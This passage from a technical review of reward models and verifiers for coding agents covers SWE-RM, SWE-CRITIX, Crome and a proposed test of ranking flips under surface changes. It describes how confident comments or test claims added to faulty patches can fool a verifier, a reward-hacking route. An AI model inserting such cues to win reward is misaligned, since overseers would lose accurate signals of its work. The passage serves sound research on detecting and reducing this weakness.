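| 1:4 | 20% | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

A mismatch in success rates may explain this pattern. Max succeeds in 67% of its runs, but only 11% of the runs used to train a verifier at 1:8 are successful, so the verifier's scores will tend to be too low. The difference of 56 percentage points is close to the measured calibration error of 0.541. The match is looser in other rows, where other factors must also contribute.

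If this is right, much of the calibration error comes from a wrong estimate of how often agents succeed. Adjusting every score in the same way could correct that without changing the ranking of the patches, so better calibration is weak evidence that a verifier has become better at reading code. Best@32 varied by no more than 12 problems for either agent, with no steady trend.

Training on runs from several agents might make a verifier rely less on surface cues, because a phrase that predicts success for one agent may not predict it for another. Combining runs from Claude Sonnet 4 with runs from the agent under evaluation raised AUC by about 0.02 compared with either source alone, but for Max, Best@32 was slightly lower with the mixture.

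Mixing agents can also create a new shortcut. If Claude's runs succeeded more often than other agents' runs in the training data, recognising Claude's writing style would help the verifier predict the label. Balancing successes and failures separately for each agent would remove this shortcut.

A longer input window had one of the clearest effects on selection. Best@32 was 66.8% with a 16,000-token window, which fit only 0.5% of the trajectories, and rose to 70.6% at 64,000 tokens and 74.4% at 256,000. These figures appear to be for Max. Much of SWE-RM's gain therefore depends on being able to read the whole run, but this doesn't show which parts the verifier uses.

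Using the final version of SWE-RM to choose among attempts solved 52 more problems than a single attempt with Flash and 38 more with Max, whose success rate rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. On Flash's runs, SWE-RM had nearly the same AUC as the much weaker SWE-Gym verifier. Verifiers with similar AUCs can therefore differ greatly in how well they select attempts, just as verifiers A and B had similar Best@K scores despite very different AUCs.

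### SWE-RM as a reward

Shum and colleagues also used SWE-RM to train an agent, both alone and together with tests. The combined reward was:

- 1 + score, if the patch passed the tests
- −0.5 + score, if the agent didn't finish
- score, otherwise

The score lies between 0 and 1, so a finished patch that fails can't receive a higher reward than one that passes. A surface cue can only change the relative rewards of runs with the same test result, or give an unfinished run a higher reward than a finished one that failed. This limits the damage much as tests do in a hybrid verifier.

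With the combined reward, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with the test reward alone. The gap is 15 problems, and each figure comes from a single attempt per problem. By the rough calculation used for the R2E-Gym ablation, the gap reaches two standard errors only if the two agents had different outcomes on at most 56 problems. The combined reward also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on all four other benchmarks, which makes a real improvement more likely.

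SWE-RM alone gave faster progress early in training but weaker progress later. On the other benchmarks, it did about as well as tests alone, much as Zeng and colleagues found for Dockerless. A less well calibrated verifier did far worse. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, the agent reached 21.0% with it and 33.0% with SWE-RM. But that verifier was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, from one agent and one collection of problems, so its failure can't be attributed to calibration alone.

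### Learning from written comparisons

The YES/NO label on a trajectory gives no reason for the result. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, tried to supply reasons. Their verifier writes an analysis of the trajectory before giving its verdict. They trained it in two stages:

1. GPT-5.5 received one successful and one failed run on the same issue and compared them. It described what each agent did, what mistakes it made, and why it succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong turned these comparisons into separate analyses of 10,390 runs and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.
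2. The model then practised on the rest of the training data, which had test results but no written analyses. In this reinforcement learning stage, it received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

They tested the model on 43,445 runs. The first row below is not a model, but what a verifier would score if it always answered "correct":

| Verifier | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Accuracy on R2E-Gym runs |
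|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 66.2% | 100% | 0% | 67.8% |
| Before training | 56.6% | 85.4% | 0.3% | 59.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 51.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 85.2% | 64.1% | 62.4% |

The original model answered "correct" almost every time it gave a usable verdict. It scored below 66.2% only because 6,286 of its answers contained no usable verdict, which counted as errors. The fine-tuned model was still slightly less accurate than always answering "correct", but it was far more useful because it rejected most of the failed runs.

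Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successful runs accepted and the share of failed runs rejected, is a fairer measure because always answering "correct" scores only 50%. The model scored 64.9% after fine-tuning and 74.7% after reinforcement learning. On the R2E-Gym part, the final model's balanced accuracy was 59.6%, so it could distinguish successful runs from failed ones to some extent, even though its ordinary accuracy there was lower than always answering "correct" would achieve.

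Most of the improvement in the second stage came from accepting more successful runs. The share of failed runs that the verifier rejected rose by less than two percentage points, and the final model still accepted 5,278 of the 14,704 failed runs. If the agent's confident claims mislead the verifier, the effect should appear in these wrongly accepted runs. Hu and Chong plan to study the errors but haven't yet reported what caused them.

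In the first stage's training data, each issue contributes one success and one failure, so the verifier can't predict the label by recognising an easy issue. The second stage's data is balanced overall but not within each issue. It includes all the remaining failures, so issues that the agent never solved supply only failures, and recognising a hard issue would earn the verifier rewards.

The test set may also reward a verifier for learning which repositories usually have hard issues. Hu and Chong put different issues in the training and test sets but didn't separate the repositories. With about 51,000 issues from 1,655 repositories, many repositories must appear in both sets, so a verifier could apply what it learned about a repository to new issues from it. All the runs also come from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the results don't show whether the verifier would work on another agent's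 writing.

Hu and Chong don't report Best@K. The test set has roughly four runs per issue, so they could measure how often the verifier scores a successful run above a failed one on the same issue. That would show how much of the 78.1% is useful for choosing patches.

The written analyses don't guarantee better judgment either. The reward in the second stage depends only on the verdict, so the model receives the same reward for a false explanation as for a sound one if both end with the right verdict.

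### Teaching a model what to ignore

Researchers have trained against surface cues more directly in general reward models, which score answers to ordinary questions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data.

The first kind teaches the reward model which qualities should matter. A language model identifies qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

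The second kind of training example teaches the model what to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so differences in length or style shouldn't change the score.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ converts it to a probability, the training losses are:

loss for a preferred answer = −ln σ(Δ)

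loss for a tie = −½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

The first loss falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. The second is lowest when the two scores are equal.

The same tie loss could be used to train a coding verifier on two versions of one patch. For a YES/NO verifier, the natural score is ln(P(YES)/P(NO)). Suppose the verifier gives a patch a P(YES) of 0.75 without a confident comment and 0.90 with it. The odds of YES are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the scores differ by Δ = ln 3, and σ(Δ) = 0.75. The tie loss is 0.837, above its minimum of 0.693, so training would push the two scores together.

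Crome improved accuracy but didn't eliminate the reliance on surface features. On one standard benchmark, it raised a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, while an earlier method reached 82.5%. It also did better than both alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving changes to answers. But these changes still lowered its accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method.

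Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to choose among several answers. With both 4 and 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than an ordinary reward model's about twice as often as worse. Crome won more often with 32 answers, but mainly because there were fewer ties.

In principle, this training should be easier with code. Srivastava and colleagues tried labelling paraphrases as ties, but they point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. A program can remove comments or rename local variables in a patch, and the tests can confirm that the patch's behaviour is unchanged. For pairs that should differ, researchers could introduce a small bug and confirm that a test now fails.

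*CodeScaler* (2026) uses a related idea to train a reward model for short programs. The researchers collected 52,574 pairs of passing and failing solutions, then added pairs in which the code answered a different problem. The added pairs made up about 30% of the data and were meant to teach the model to check whether the code fits the task. This should help the model reject irrelevant code, but most incorrect patches address the right issue and get some detail wrong. The added pairs also don't vary the code's style while keeping its behaviour fixed.

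### Correcting a model after training

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) corrects a reward model's scores without retraining or otherwise changing the model. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that translates the reward model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

The researchers first looked for small changes that reversed the reward model's choice between two answers. In one example, the question was when the Declaration of Independence was signed. When they added a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one "helpful and safe", the model preferred the worse answer. This resembles adding a "correct code" comment to a faulty program.

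They then trained a small correction that raises or lowers the score according to the active features. They trained it to restore the original order when an answer has been altered and to change nothing otherwise. On altered pairs not used in training, the correction restored 81.3% to 100% of the choices reversed by added phrases, depending on the model and dataset, but 20.5% to 82.1% of those reversed by paraphrasing.

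The correction also did some harm, leaving the reward model with between 85% and 100% accuracy on unaltered pairs it had previously ranked correctly. A coding verifier might lose more accuracy, because suppressing everything an agent wrote about its tests would remove evidence along with the bias.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't show how common these reversals are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the changes that reversed the model's choice. Its experiments also used chat answers, so it is unknown whether the method would work on patches.

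### A test with matched patches

To show that training has made a verifier rely less on surface cues, researchers would need to change those cues and measure the effect. Neither Shum and colleagues nor Hu and Chong report such a test, but the data for one already exists.

For each issue, researchers could take a correct patch and an incorrect one, make a second version of each with a different surface, and run the hidden tests again to confirm the labels. If s is the verifier's score, c and w are the original correct and incorrect patches, and c′ and w′ are the new versions, the ranking flips when:

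s(c) > s(w), but s(c′) < s(w′)

The flip rate is the share of correctly ranked pairs of patches that end up in the wrong order. This definition is adapted from the one for instability in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Both patches in a pair address the same issue, so recognising easy issues doesn't help the verifier rank them.

Suppose two verifiers each rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and the surface change is a confident comment:

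| Which patch gets the comment | Verifier M: pairs ranked correctly | Verifier N: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 79 |
| Only the correct one | 82 | 95 |
| Only the incorrect one | 78 | 56 |

M and N look identical on ordinary patches and nearly identical when both patches have the comment. When only the incorrect patch has it, M's flip rate is 2/80 (2.5%) and N's is 24/80 (30%). The test should therefore include changes to one patch at a time, as in the calculation based on Moon and colleagues' data.

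A verifier that ignored the patch would never change its ranking, so a low flip rate isn't enough to show that a verifier judges the code. The test also needs pairs of patches that look almost the same but behave differently. In the Django example, researchers could copy Patch A and change `\Z` back to `$` in one class, leaving the comments and the agent's summary unchanged. A verifier that judges the code should give the damaged copy a lower score. A harder version would add a confident comment to the damaged copy only.

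Work on detecting security flaws is a partial model for training and testing a verifier to judge the code. *VISION* (2025) trains a vulnerability detector on functions paired with altered versions, such as a harmless function paired with a vulnerable one. It reports average accuracy, accuracy on pairs, and accuracy on the group of examples where the detector does worst. For a coding verifier, that group might be incorrect patches with confident summaries.

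Several details would affect the result:

- **Names.** Hidden tests may import a function by name, so only local names are safe to change. The replacements should also make sense, unlike the random letters in Moon and colleagues' experiment.
- **Claims and tone.** Replacing "Great, the fix works!" with "The fix works" changes only the tone, while deleting "all tests pass" removes a claim. Researchers should measure these effects separately.
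- **Unfamiliar text.** Any added comment might change the score simply because it is new. A neutral comment of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from its meaning.
- **Inconsistent verdicts.** Scoring the original pairs twice would show how many flips occur without any change.
- **Cues from training.** A verifier trained to ignore one set of comments may still respond to others, so the test should include cues that the training data didn't.

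This test would take little compute, because no agent would have to run again. A YES/NO verifier would only have to read each altered patch or trajectory once, and Jain and colleagues have already released many runs per issue with their verifier's scores. With 400 correctly ranked pairs and a true flip rate of 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell verifiers like M and N apart.
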